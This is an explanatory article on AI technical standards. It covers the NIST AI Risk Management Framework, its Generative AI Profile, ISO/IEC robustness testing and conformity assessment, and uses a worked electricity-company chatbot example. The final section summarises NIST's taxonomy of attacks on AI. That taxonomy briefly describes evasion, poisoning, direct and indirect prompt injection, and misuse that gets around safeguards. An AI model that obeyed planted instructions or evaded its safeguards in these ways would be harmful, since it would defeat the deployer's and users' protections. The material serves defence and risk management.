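# Technical Standards for AI Systems and the Use of NIST Frameworks as Baselines

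## What AI standards are and how a voluntary document becomes a baseline

A technical standard is a published document that sets requirements, methods or vocabulary for a product, process or organisation. Standards for artificial intelligence (AI) cover topics such as how to test a model's accuracy, what a company should record about its training data, and who in the company is responsible for the risks. Most are voluntary, but a customer or government examiner may still want a hospital's diagnostic software or a bank's loan-scoring model compared with an outside document. A document used this way is a baseline, whether or not the law requires its use. In the United States, the usual baseline is the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released in January 2023.

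### Standards, laws, principles, frameworks and benchmarks

NIST's *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (2024) uses the definition of a standard from an older international vocabulary, ISO/IEC Guide 2. Guide 2 defines a standard as "a document, established by consensus and approved by a recognized body", which provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for repeated use. A company's internal testing manual may be excellent and still fall outside this definition, because nobody outside the company agreed to it.

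Laws, principles, frameworks, standards and benchmarks would each apply differently to a program that ranks job applicants. A law against discrimination binds the employer, and a court can penalise a breach. A principle, such as "AI should be fair", states an aim but not how to check it. A framework sets out a process in which the employer names someone responsible, works out whom the ranking could hurt, measures that risk and acts on the results. A standard can go further and specify how to calculate the gap in selection rates between groups. A benchmark is a set of test cases, here perhaps a thousand invented CVs, with a rule for scoring a system's results. Someone must separately decide what score is good enough, in a law, a standard or a contract. NIST counts benchmarks, datasets and reference implementations among the tools that help people apply a standard.

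The AI RMF is hard to classify. NIST developed it through a public process that included a request for information and several drafts and workshops, according to a NIST fact sheet (2025), so it has some of the consensus that Guide 2 calls for. But it is guidance. arc42's *NIST AI RMF*, an entry in a reference work on software quality, contrasts it with a prescriptive standard because it describes a process for managing risk and leaves the particular controls open. In the text that AGORA's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* reproduces, NIST wrote that the framework's actions "do not constitute a checklist" and left the choice of metrics and their threshold values to human judgment. Two employers could therefore both follow the framework faithfully while one accepts a gap between groups that the other would reject.

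### Four types of standard

Standards differ in what they fix, and so in what an organisation can show by meeting them.

Vocabulary standards define terms. ISO/IEC TS 5723, a 2022 specification, defines robustness roughly as the ability to maintain a level of performance in varied circumstances. NIST copied that definition into the AI RMF, along with those for reliability, accuracy and safety. Without an agreed meaning, one supplier can call a system robust because it withstands attacks and another because it copes with blurry photographs.

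A test-method standard specifies how to measure something. ISO/IEC TS 4213, also from 2022, covers how to measure a model's performance at classification, which means sorting items such as emails or X-rays into classes. It is meant to let two laboratories that test the same model report comparable figures, and it contains no pass mark.

Product requirements apply to the AI system itself. IEEE 7001, from 2021, defines levels of transparency for autonomous systems, with separate scales for ordinary users, accident investigators and other groups. An assessor can test whether a given robot or vehicle reaches a particular level.

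Management-system standards cover how an organisation works. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, requires an organisation to have an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. A company can do all of this and still ship a poor model, because the standard sets no figure for accuracy or bias. A buyer therefore cannot learn from a management certificate how often a product errs.

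Any of these can be "horizontal", applying across sectors, or "vertical", written for one sector. How soon a good standard can be written depends on the science. In its 2024 plan, NIST ranked topics by readiness. It listed terminology, risk management, security, privacy, training-data practices, and test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV, which produces evidence about how a system performs) among the urgent and ready topics, though it judged that some of their sub-topics needed more study. It considered that conformity assessment and test datasets needed more scientific work, and that techniques for explaining a model's decisions needed much more basic research. *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (Dunietz, Latonero and Roberts, 2025), the April 2025 edition, differs only in minor editorial points, so the ranking seems to have stayed the same through a change of administration.

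NIST worried that a standard drafted ahead of the science could prove "unhelpful, counterproductive, or even technically incoherent". Waiting also has a drawback. *Towards an Approach for Evaluating the Impact of AI Standards* (Lane, 2025), written for NIST by Julia Lane of New York University, describes AI standardisation as a trailing-edge function, meaning that products can reach the market before any standard for them exists.

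### The bodies that write them

The members of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are national standards bodies. Their joint AI committee, SC 42, produced ISO/IEC 42001. Their European counterparts, CEN and CENELEC, also have a joint AI committee, which is drafting standards to support the European Union's AI Act. Some of these may become "harmonised" standards, and anyone who follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the law. IEEE, a professional association of engineers, runs its own standards programme.

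NIST, by contrast, is a measurement agency within the US Department of Commerce. Its scientists maintain reference materials, develop test methods and publish guidelines. NIST describes the federal government as one of many participants in a standards system led by the private sector. The agency coordinates the federal side and does preparatory work for standards. The NIST AI Consortium, through which outside organisations work with the agency, has six task groups, according to the American National Standards Institute's *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026). One of them is devoted to a "zero draft" on TEVV. A zero draft is a preliminary text that a standards organisation can develop.

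NIST has no regulatory power to approve a model, forbid its sale or fine its developer. The OECD's entry *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) classes the AI RMF as voluntary and non-binding. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the policy in May 2025, saying that people want a place to ask whether someone has checked a model and that "we're not going to regulate it", according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

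### "Super intelligence" in federal titles

Lutnick was referring to a centre inside NIST that has changed its name twice. It began as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, NIST announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) (NIST, 2025). In 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its work includes voluntary agreements with developers, evaluations of capabilities that may endanger national security, and help for industry with voluntary standards.

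The newer name matches a wider change in federal vocabulary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump issued Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), which directs federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "AI" in correspondence, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents. Existing statutes, regulations and contracts keep their wording unless amended, as the law firm Wiley (2026) explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence” and Signals Potential Federal Legislative Changes*.

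The new term covers the same technologies as before because the order uses the existing statutory definition of AI, as *AI by any other name?* (Dickey, 2026) notes. That definition includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans set, so a model that scores loan applications counts as super intelligence in a federal document. Elsewhere, the word typically means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). The president also asked his science adviser to propose a statutory definition of SI within 60 days, so the two terms may not stay equivalent.

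Usage is mixed for now. Giella found both terms on the websites of several federal departments, and California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep "artificial intelligence". NIST's topic page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), has the new heading, but the AI RMF listed under it keeps its old name. NIST's news list includes both CAISI and CAISSI because older items keep the older name. Newer documents use the new term, as in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where "uplift" means the extra ability that a system gives its users. SI and AI can be read as the same thing, at least in NIST's titles. Wiley's lawyers see a possible difficulty later if federal terms diverge from those in international standards, state laws and companies' compliance programmes.

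### Conformity assessment

Conformity assessment means checking whether a product, process or organisation meets specified requirements. The organisation can do the check itself and issue a declaration, or a customer can do it, or an independent certification body can do it and award a certificate. In accreditation, an authority checks the competence of certification bodies or testing laboratories. NIST accredits laboratories in some fields, which is different from certifying what they test. These checks all depend on requirements that an auditor can judge as met or unmet. ISO/IEC 42001 has such requirements, and certification bodies issue certificates against it.

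The AI RMF has no such requirements, and NIST issues no certificate for it. Two compliance firms, Modulos and IS Partners, both say so in *NIST AI RMF*, and neither has an obvious reason to play down a certificate if one existed. Modulos adds that anyone who advertises "NIST AI RMF certification" is referring to a private training certificate. Some private schemes go beyond training. The RAI Institute, a non-profit organisation, runs a certification programme that incorporates the framework's concepts alongside legal requirements and other principles. A certificate from such a scheme shows that the scheme's owner was satisfied, so its value depends on the owner's criteria.

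By itself, a company's claim to be "aligned with" the AI RMF doesn't show how much of the framework it has applied. NIST groups the framework's activities under four functions (Govern, Map, Measure and Manage), divides these into categories and subcategories, and lets users apply all of them or only some. A company can truthfully say that it uses the framework whether it has applied a handful of subcategories or all of them.

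### How a voluntary text comes to bind

Organisations can still end up with little choice about a voluntary document. There are six main routes.

- A legislature can write a standard or framework into a statute, so that following it becomes a legal duty.
- A statute can instead offer a safe harbour, meaning full or partial legal protection for an organisation that followed a named framework; Modulos gives Texas's HB 149 as a case where alignment with the AI RMF supports a defence.
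- A public or private buyer can put the document into a procurement contract, after which the supplier owes compliance in the same way that it owes delivery.
- Government supervisors, such as bank examiners, can compare an institution's practice with a text that no rule obliges it to adopt.
- Customers can ask about a framework in their vendor questionnaires, and a supplier without a good answer may lose the sale.
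- In a lawsuit over negligence, either side can offer a published standard as evidence of what reasonable care would have looked like.

If an examiner asks a bank how it manages the risks of its models, the bank has a reason to ask its model suppliers the same question, so the framework can reach firms that no examiner visits. Modulos describes the AI RMF as an expected baseline for organisations that sell to regulated US buyers. This fits the pattern, but Modulos sells compliance services and doesn't say how many buyers expect it.

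### Whether a framework is cited, followed and effective

A document could become a baseline through all six routes without changing how anyone builds or runs an AI system. We therefore need separate evidence on whether a framework is cited, whether organisations follow it, and whether following it reduces harm.

Suppose a lender's annual report names the AI RMF. Readers can confirm the citation in a minute. To learn whether the lender follows the framework, someone has to check its records for who approved the model, which tests the staff ran, and what they changed after a bad result. Even good records don't show whether the framework reduced harm. Only a comparison with similar lenders, or with the same lender in earlier years, could show that the lender wrongly refused fewer applicants because of the framework.

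Evidence of that last kind is hard to get. Lane found no formal or shared method for measuring how AI standards affect innovation and trust, which she takes to be their goals, and she cites NIST's observation that most standards organisations do not track the impact of their standards after completing them. Part of the difficulty is that adoption is voluntary, so the firms that adopt a standard may have differed from the rest beforehand. A careful company may both adopt a framework and have fewer accidents, and a simple comparison would attribute the fewer accidents to the framework. Many products also draw on several standards at once, so it is hard to isolate the effect of any one. The outcome itself may also be hard to measure. Lane gives the example of bias, where a measure that suits hiring software may not suit farming or security.

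## How the NIST AI Risk Management Framework works

Congress ordered the framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. NIST developed it over 18 months with more than 240 organisations from industry, universities, civil society and government, according to *AI Risk Management Framework*, a page of NIST's online resource centre. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is just over 40 pages long. Its first part explains what NIST means by risk and by a trustworthy system. The second part contains the "Core", four tables of outcomes for organisations that build or use AI.

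### Risk as likelihood and harm

NIST defines risk as a composite of an event's probability and the size of its consequences. The consequences can be good or bad, because NIST adapted the definition from ISO 31000, a general risk-management standard that covers opportunities as well as threats. NIST gives no formula for combining probability and consequences, so a company may multiply them or sort its risks into a grid of low, medium and high.

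NIST wants the most urgent attention to go to risks of serious injury or death, even when they are unlikely. Suppose an electricity company puts a chatbot on its website to answer customers' questions. The chatbot might often get a bill's due date wrong, and the customer would have to phone the company. Very rarely, it might tell someone that they can safely move a fallen power line, which could kill them. If the company looked only at likelihood, it would focus on the due dates.

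The company also has to consider more than its own losses, because NIST counts harm to individuals, communities, society and the environment, including people who never use the system, such as a neighbour who helps move the power line.

Both likelihood and harm can be hard to estimate. A company that buys a model may not know how its developer measured the risks, or the developer may have used measures that don't suit the buyer's purpose. Laboratory results may not hold in actual use. People can game or oversimplify a metric. If the system replaces human work, the company also needs to know how often its staff made the same mistake, and NIST concedes that this comparison is difficult because people and machines do the task differently. NIST also warns that a missing measurement doesn't show whether a risk is high or low.

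### Seven characteristics and the trade-offs between them

NIST lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy AI system.

- Valid and reliable: there is objective evidence that the system works for its intended use, and it keeps working over time.
- Safe: under defined conditions, the system doesn't endanger life, health, property or the environment.
- Secure and resilient: the system resists attacks and unauthorised access, and it recovers from unexpected events.
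- Accountable and transparent: people who deal with the system can get information about it and its outputs, and someone answers for the results.
- Explainable and interpretable: people can find out how the system reached an output and what that output means for them.
- Privacy-enhanced: the system's design protects values such as anonymity, confidentiality and people's control over their data.
- Fair, with harmful bias managed: the organisation deals with bias from institutions and society, from data and algorithms, and from human thinking, any of which can arise without prejudice or intent.

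In NIST's diagram, validity and reliability form the base for the other characteristics, since a chatbot that gives wrong answers is of little use even if it is private and secure. Accountability and transparency run alongside all the others. Outsiders would struggle to discover the flaws of an opaque system, although a transparent one may still be unfair or insecure.

An organisation can't maximise all seven characteristics at once. NIST gives the example of a more accurate model that is harder to interpret, and notes that accuracy and robustness can conflict. Techniques that protect privacy can also make a model less accurate when data are scarce, which can then affect decisions about fairness. If the electricity company deletes chat records after a day to protect customers' privacy, it can't investigate a dangerous answer that someone reports a week later.

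Measurement can show that a trade-off exists and how large it is, but according to NIST it can't determine which side to favour, because that depends on the values at stake. NIST asks the organisation to choose transparently and be able to justify its choice, but it considers highly secure but unfair systems undesirable, as well as accurate but opaque ones.

### Govern, Map, Measure and Manage

The Core's four functions contain 19 categories and 72 subcategories. NIST words the subcategories as outcomes, and most of them don't specify who must achieve them. Most users would start with Govern, then move to Map, and then to Measure or Manage. Once a governance structure exists, they can perform the functions in any order, and NIST expects them to repeat the process.

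Govern has 6 categories and 19 subcategories. It applies to the whole organisation, while the other functions can apply to a single system. An organisation that carries out Govern knows its legal duties, keeps an inventory of its AI systems, trains its staff and has a procedure for retiring systems safely. It also has a plan for failures in high-risk third-party systems or data. GOVERN 2.3 is unusual in naming who is responsible: "Executive leadership of the organization takes responsibility for decisions about risks" from developing and deploying AI.

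Map establishes the context and has 5 categories and 18 subcategories. The organisation writes down what the system is for, who will use it, which laws apply, the limits of the system's knowledge and how people will oversee it. Under MAP 1.5, "Organizational risk tolerances are determined and documented." MAP 5.1 covers the likelihood and magnitude of each impact, which an organisation can estimate from past uses of similar systems, public incident reports and feedback from outsiders. By the end of Map, the organisation should know enough to make a first decision on whether to go ahead.

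Measure has 4 categories and 22 subcategories, 13 of them in the category on evaluating systems for trustworthy characteristics. MEASURE 2.11 requires only that "Fairness and bias" are "evaluated and results are documented", so an organisation could find a large bias, record it and still satisfy the subcategory. MEASURE 2.6, on safety, is stricter. Under it, the organisation demonstrates that the system is safe and that "its residual negative risk does not exceed the risk tolerance". Under MEASURE 1.3, assessors who didn't build the system help evaluate it, and under MEASURE 1.1, the organisation documents any risk that it will not or cannot measure.

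The Manage function has 4 categories and 13 subcategories. The organisation decides whether the system achieves its purpose and whether to proceed, then ranks the risks and responds to them. MANAGE 1.3 lists the possible responses as "mitigating, transferring, avoiding, or accepting". Later subcategories cover ways to switch off a system that does not work as intended, monitoring after launch, and telling affected people about incidents.

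### Who sets the limits

The MEASURE 2.6 test depends on a risk tolerance that the organisation chooses. NIST defines risk tolerance as an organisation's readiness to bear a risk in order to achieve its objectives, and says the AI RMF "does not prescribe" it. Organisations should first follow any limits set by law, sector rules or professional requirements. Where none exist, NIST tells them to "define reasonable risk tolerance" but gives no test of what is reasonable. It also leaves the choice of metrics and their pass marks to the user.

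The framework sets no universal limit on error rates, for good reason. It covers every sector and every kind of AI, and an error rate that is harmless in a film recommender could be lethal in a hospital. A single limit would be too strict for some uses and too lax for others. The drawback is that a company that wants to launch a product also sets the standard that the product must meet.

NIST says that development and deployment should stop safely if severe harm is occurring, significant harm is imminent or catastrophic risks are present, until the organisation can manage the risk. But the organisation itself judges whether its case meets any of these conditions. NIST also accepts that the framework may not yet be readily applicable where nobody has settled what risk is tolerable, and that using it will not by itself give an organisation the right incentives.

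### The Playbook and profiles

The Core tables describe each outcome in a sentence or two, which gives little help to someone who has to produce it. The Playbook, an online companion, suggests actions for each subcategory. For example, its entry on legal requirements suggests that the organisation maintain policies for training staff about the law that applies to their AI work. One entry under Manage suggests documenting how the organisation determined its risk tolerance and reviewing that tolerance as monitoring results come in. Entries also list questions that the organisation can answer in its records. NIST describes the Playbook as "neither a checklist nor set of steps to be followed in its entirety", and organisations can use as much or as little of it as they like.

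A profile adapts the framework to a particular setting. NIST describes use-case profiles, such as one for hiring, and cross-sectoral profiles for things that many industries share, such as large language models (the technology behind most chatbots). An organisation can also write a Current Profile of what it does now and a Target Profile of what it wants to do, then use the gaps between them to plan its work. For example, if only the electricity company's developers test its chatbot, and the target is independent testing of every release, the plan must include finding independent testers. NIST prescribes no template, so two companies' profiles may look different.

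### The Generative AI Profile

NIST's most detailed profile is *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), usually known as the Generative AI Profile or NIST AI 600-1. NIST released it on 26 July 2024 under an executive order from President Biden. It covers systems that produce text, images, sound or other content, and describes twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse.

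| Risk | What it covers |
|---|---|
| CBRN information or capabilities | Easier access to knowledge useful for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
| Confabulation | False content that the system states with confidence |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Threats, incitement, and advice on self-harm or crime |
| Data privacy | Leaks or misuse of personal and sensitive data |
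| Environmental impacts | Effects of the computing that training and use require |
| Harmful bias or homogenization | Stereotypes, worse performance for some groups or languages, and overly uniform output |
| Human-AI configuration | People relying too much on a system, avoiding it needlessly or becoming emotionally entangled with it |
| Information integrity | Easier production and spread of false or misleading content |
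| Information security | Help for hackers, and new ways to attack the AI system itself |
| Intellectual property | Unauthorised copying of protected work, and exposure of trade secrets |
| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Includes synthetic child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent |
| Value chain and component integration | Data, models or software from suppliers that nobody has properly traced or checked |

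Confabulation is the risk that many people call hallucination. NIST notes the objection that "hallucination" attributes a human trait to a machine. A language model predicts the next word from statistical patterns in its training data, so the same process can produce a correct sentence or a false one.

NIST limited the profile to risks for which evidence existed in mid-2024 and left out speculative risks from more advanced systems. On biological weapons, for example, NIST relied on studies in which the models of that time gave little help beyond what a search engine provides, so a company that assesses a 2026 model needs newer evidence.

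Most of the document consists of 212 suggested actions, with 58 under Govern, 39 under Map, 72 under Measure and 43 under Manage. Each has a code that links it to the Core. In GV-1.3-002, "GV" stands for Govern, "1.3" for subcategory GOVERN 1.3 and "002" for the second action in that subcategory. GOVERN 1.3 concerns procedures for deciding how much risk management a system needs, given the organisation's risk tolerance. The action is more specific. It is to "Establish minimum thresholds for performance or assurance criteria" and review them before approving deployment. NIST tags the action with three risks, including confabulation, and assigns the subcategory to people who do governance and oversight. A company worried about false answers can therefore search for the confabulation tag and see which staff each action concerns.

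The suggested actions cover 49 of the 72 subcategories. The gaps exist because NIST wrote the profile with a public working group that concentrated on governance, testing before deployment, incident disclosure and content provenance (tracing where content came from). MAP 1.5, on setting risk tolerance, and MANAGE 1.1, on deciding whether to proceed, have no suggested actions. Actions under other subcategories, such as GV-1.3-002, give some advice on both, but none specifies an acceptable error rate.

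### Following one risk through the four functions

The electricity company can use these documents to deal with wrong safety advice. The people, events and figures in this example are invented, and NIST does not prescribe any of the job titles or document names.

The company starts with Govern, before anyone configures the chatbot. Its executive committee adopts a policy that makes the head of customer service responsible for the system and gives the chief safety engineer a veto over its answers about electrical danger. Following GV-3.2-003, which concerns the queries that a system should refuse, the committee decides that the chatbot must not generate its own advice about fallen lines, burning smells or generators. It must instead give the emergency number and a text that the safety engineers have approved. Following GV-1.3-002, the committee also sets a limit of one unsafe answer per 1,000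 questions about a hazard.

For Map, the product manager writes a context record with help from safety engineers and call-centre staff. The call-centre staff point out that customers in danger seldom use the word "emergency". They are more likely to complain that the power has been out since breakfast, ask for a refund and mention in passing that a wire is lying across the drive. The company expects 200,000 chats a year, of which about 1,000 (one in 200) will involve a hazard. The committee's threshold of 0.1% would therefore allow about one dangerous answer a year. The chief safety engineer records the possible harm as death. The product manager takes the figure back to the committee, because members may judge "one a year" differently from "0.1%". The committee keeps the threshold, and the head of customer service approves the chatbot for testing only.

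The Measure function produces a test report. The testers come from another department, in line with MEASURE 1.3. They write 2,000 hazard questions and compare the chatbot's replies with answers from the safety engineers, as MP-2.3-001 suggests. The prefix MP places this action under Map, although it describes a test, so a company that divides its staff strictly by function could overlook it. Six replies are unsafe, or three per 1,000, which is three times the limit. In five of them, the customer had mentioned the hazard in the middle of a complaint about a bill. The testers report the result and have no say in whether to launch.

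The head of customer service must now choose a response under the Manage function. Accepting the risk would break the policy, and avoiding it would mean giving up the chatbot. The company mitigates the risk with a separate filter that checks each message first, responds to anything about a hazard with the approved text, and passes the message to a human agent. The testers then try 2,000 new questions and find no unsafe replies.

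A chatbot that really gave one unsafe answer per 1,000 would still have about a 14% chance of passing such a test by luck. The testers run another 1,000 questions, again without a failure, which lowers the chance to about 5%. The chief safety engineer is satisfied with that, though a stricter engineer might have wanted 1%. Neither the AI RMF nor the Generative AI Profile gives a figure for how sure a company should be.

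The executive committee signs a launch decision that records the remaining risk. The decision comes with a shutdown plan based on MG-2.4-004, which concerns criteria for deactivating a system. After any confirmed unsafe answer, the manager on duty can switch the chatbot off without asking anyone. The company also keeps a log of errors and near misses, as suggested in MG-4.3-002, and staff read a sample of real chats every week.

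Three months later, the log shows that a customer wrote in Spanish about a sparking meter and got a reply about tariffs. All the test questions had been in English. The duty manager switches the chatbot off, the product manager adds Spanish-speaking customers to the context record, and the testers write test questions in Spanish.

Another company might have set its threshold at one unsafe answer per 100. It would have launched after the first test and could expect about three dangerous answers each year, but its files would hold the same kinds of document. Someone who read both sets of files could see the difference and challenge it, because each company had to write down its threshold. Customers could do so only if the companies chose to show them the files.

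### The revision and the dispute over it

NIST had expected to formally review the framework by 2028, but in July 2025 the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* instructed NIST to revise the AI RMF "to eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change".

The administration gave free speech as its reason. According to the plan, AI will have a large role in education, work and the media, so developers should build it with freedom of expression in mind, and the AI that the government buys should reflect "truth rather than social engineering agendas". The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *America’s AI action plan aims to gut regulation and expand manufacturing* (2025) connects the instruction with an executive order on AI that calls diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) a "destructive" ideology that distorts facts about race and sex.

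Critics object that the plan introduces a political slant of its own. *Trump ai action plan explainer*, a copy on thevergetoday.pages.dev of an article from the technology site The Verge, says some of the plan's policies are designed to help encode the president's "preferred politics" in AI, and cites the revision of the framework as an example. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists criticizes the plan as a whole, arguing that the United States has little AI regulation to remove compared with Europe. This criticism partly applies to the AI RMF too, since the framework is voluntary and deleting words from it removes no legal duty.

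AI RMF 1.0 doesn't contain the words "misinformation" or "climate change". "Misinformation" does appear in the Generative AI Profile, which the plan doesn't mention. The AI RMF does discuss diversity. GOVERN 3 gives priority to "Workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility processes", MAP 1.2 refers to demographic diversity among the people who establish a system's context, and an appendix lists DEI experts among those who may help design a system. NIST argues for diverse teams on practical grounds, saying that they share ideas and assumptions more openly, which makes problems easier to spot.

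A light edit could remove these phrases and change little else. A heavier edit could also remove MEASURE 2.12, on environmental impact, or weaken the material on fairness, although the instruction mentions neither. If NIST deleted the whole GOVERN 3 category, it would also lose GOVERN 3.2, on who oversees an AI system and what their duties are. Five actions in the Generative AI Profile, including GV-3.2-003, would then refer to a subcategory that no longer exists. The electricity company used GV-3.2-003 to decide what its chatbot should refuse to answer.

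As of 5 December 2026, NIST's own pages show no published successor to AI RMF 1.0, although several other websites describe an "AI RMF 2.0" as already published. In June 2026, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, the agency's main page on the subject, carried the notice "The AI RMF 1.0 is being revised." In late August, NIST's *Executive Summary*, an online copy of the framework's opening pages, still had a notice that a revision was in progress. NIST plans to update the Playbook after the revision. In mid-November, NIST's page on its AI programme, under its new "SI" name, did not mention a finished revision. The number 2.0 is also a guess, because under NIST's numbering rules a minor revision would be version 1.1.

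The profile for critical infrastructure is at an earlier stage. On 7 April 2026, NIST published a two-page outline, *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), which doesn't include a draft of the profile. The profile is for operators in sectors including energy, water and transportation, according to the American National Standards Institute, and NIST has invited them to join a community of interest and help shape it. Sheh and Stanley want it to help operators tell their suppliers what they need from an AI system. They emphasise predictable behaviour, resistance to attack, and systems that fail safely or lose performance gradually. Their examples include software that monitors a plant, agents that respond to cyberattacks, and robots with backup safety systems. They don't mention customer-service chatbots, so the electricity company may find the finished profile more useful for its control room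 than for its website.

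## What standards require on robustness, security and bias

The AI RMF recommends that organisations evaluate robustness, security and bias but leaves the methods to more specialised documents. ISO and IEC have a series on testing robustness. NIST maintains a catalogue of attacks on AI and is adapting its general list of security controls to AI systems. All three bodies have published guidance on bias, but the best-known numerical threshold, the "four-fifths rule", comes from US employment guidelines of 1978. The federal government is now trying to withdraw those guidelines.

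### Robustness

The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers neural networks, the kind of model behind most current AI. Its first part, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2021), defines robustness as a system's ability to maintain its level of performance "under any circumstances". No system that relies on a camera could meet that definition literally, because thick enough fog would block its view. In practice, whoever plans the test decides which circumstances to include.

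This first part is a technical report, so it gives background and contains no requirements. The AI RMF has two relevant subcategories, neither of which specifies a test or a score. Under MEASURE 2.5, an organisation demonstrates that its system is valid and reliable, and documents the limits on using it outside the conditions in which it was developed. MEASURE 2.6, on safety, also covers whether the system can fail safely when used beyond its knowledge limits, and whether the safety metrics reflect robustness.

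ISO/IEC describe the evaluation in six steps. An evaluator states the goal and the metrics, writes a testing protocol, runs the tests, analyses the results, interprets them, and decides whether the system has met the goal. If it hasn't, the evaluator returns to an earlier step, which can mean planning new tests or changing the metrics. Changing a metric can be reasonable, because the first one may have been bad, but it can also turn a failure into a pass. Anyone who relies on the final report should therefore ask to see the first protocol as well.

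A robustness goal has to be specific. For example, ISO/IEC reject a requirement that a network be robust to inputs unlike those in its training data, because the same network could comply fully or not at all, depending on which inputs someone picks.

There are three groups of methods for assessing robustness. Statistical methods measure performance on test data and compare the results under different conditions. Formal methods use mathematical proof. Empirical methods rely on experiment, observation and expert judgment, as when a company tries a system on site with a few users. Empirical results depend partly on the observers' opinions, so another team may not be able to reproduce them. ISO/IEC expect evaluators to combine methods, since each gives only a partial indication of robustness.

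### A test with 500 photographs

Suppose the electricity company with the chatbot also wants a model that sorts drone photographs of insulators into "cracked" and "sound". The figures are invented. Engineers have established the condition of 500 insulators, and the model classifies 470 of the original photographs correctly, or 94%. When testers add blur and artificial fog to the same photographs, the model classifies 405 correctly, or 81%.

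A different set of 500 photographs would have given a slightly different figure. The usual approximation for the 95% margin of error on a proportion *p* from *n* cases is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = 1.96 × √(0.81 × 0.19/500) ≈ 0.034,

or about 3.4 percentage points. The model's accuracy in this kind of fog is therefore probably between 77.6% and 84.4%.

Because the testers used the same photographs twice, they can also count how many answers changed. Say 70 went from right to wrong and 5 from wrong to right. The drop of 13 points then has a margin of error of about 3.2 points, so it is too large to put down to chance. Errors have roughly tripled, from 30 to 95.

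ISO/IEC don't say whether 81% is acceptable. They say a statistical assessment needs one or more thresholds, but describe the evaluation as "case-specific" because organisations and situations call for different goals. A general threshold would be hard to write, partly because the 81% depends on the fog as much as on the model. Testers who added twice as much fog would have got a lower figure.

Accuracy also gives a missed crack and a false alarm equal weight. If 100 of the 500 insulators are cracked, a model that labelled every photograph "sound" would score 80%, one percentage point less than this one. The company would learn more from the share of cracks that the model finds. A model that is right 81% of the time may be useful if an engineer rechecks every foggy photograph, but dangerous if the company cancels inspections based on the model's labels.

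If the company had set its limit at 75% in advance, the model would have passed clearly, and at 85% it would have failed. With a limit of 80%, the measured result passes, but the true figure could easily be below the limit. To reduce the margin of error to one percentage point, the testers would need about 5,900 photographs. ISO/IEC recommend a statistical test for this decision but leave the choice of test to the evaluator.

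### What a proof of robustness covers

No test can cover every possible input. A two-pixel colour picture with the usual 256 levels each of red, green and blue has about 281 trillion possible versions. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), the second part of the series and a full international standard, therefore sets out how to use formal methods.

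The evaluator describes the network as a mathematical function and writes the requirement as a statement that is either true or false, such as "if the network labels this photograph 'car', changing any one pixel will not change the label." A solver or similar program then searches for a proof that the network meets the requirement or for a counterexample, and may find neither.

The evaluator must also define the domain, the set of inputs that the claim covers. ISO/IEC illustrate this with a face detector whose domain might include only faces of at least 40 by 40 pixels, typically with more than 70% of the face visible. A developer is free to choose other numbers. One property to check within the domain is stability, the extent to which the output stays the same when the input changes.

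Such a proof is stronger than any test result but usually covers a narrower claim. A proof about single-pixel changes gives the electricity company no assurance about fog, which changes all the pixels in ways that are hard to write as a formula. ISO/IEC acknowledge that formal methods can also become impractical for large networks. A company can learn from the standard how to prove a requirement, but it still has to decide which requirement is worth proving.

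### Security and the taxonomy of attacks

Unlike fog, an attacker looks for the model's weaknesses. ISO/IEC note that small, deliberate changes to a picture can make a network misidentify an object, and that the known remedies are only partly effective. A model could therefore do well on 500 foggy photographs and still fail on one that an attacker has altered.

In the AI RMF, a secure system maintains confidentiality, integrity and availability, meaning that it keeps secrets, prevents tampering and works when people need it. Under MEASURE 2.7, the organisation evaluates security and resilience and documents the results. As with bias, it can do this even if the results are poor.

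To evaluate security, an organisation needs a list of what could go wrong. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (NIST AI 100-2; Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) is NIST's list. It classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, access and knowledge, among other things. The OECD summarises the main classes, which cover both predictive AI, such as the insulator model, and generative AI, such as the chatbot.

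| Class of attack | What the attacker does |
|---|---|
| Evasion | Alters an input so that a trained model gets it wrong |
| Poisoning | Tampers with training data or with the model itself |
| Privacy attack | Uses access to a model to learn about its training data or its workings |
| Supply-chain attack | Compromises data, models or software that other organisations build on |
| Direct prompt injection | Gives a generative system instructions that override the deployer's |
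| Indirect prompt injection | Plants instructions in material that the system will later read, such as a web page |
| Misuse | Gets around safeguards so that the system helps with something harmful |

The classes call for different defences. The electricity company can check its training photographs for signs of poisoning, but that won't protect the chatbot from an instruction in a customer's email. Vassilev and colleagues describe ways to reduce the risk from each class and assess the limits of those techniques. Their document is a vocabulary and a guide, so an organisation can't pass or fail it.

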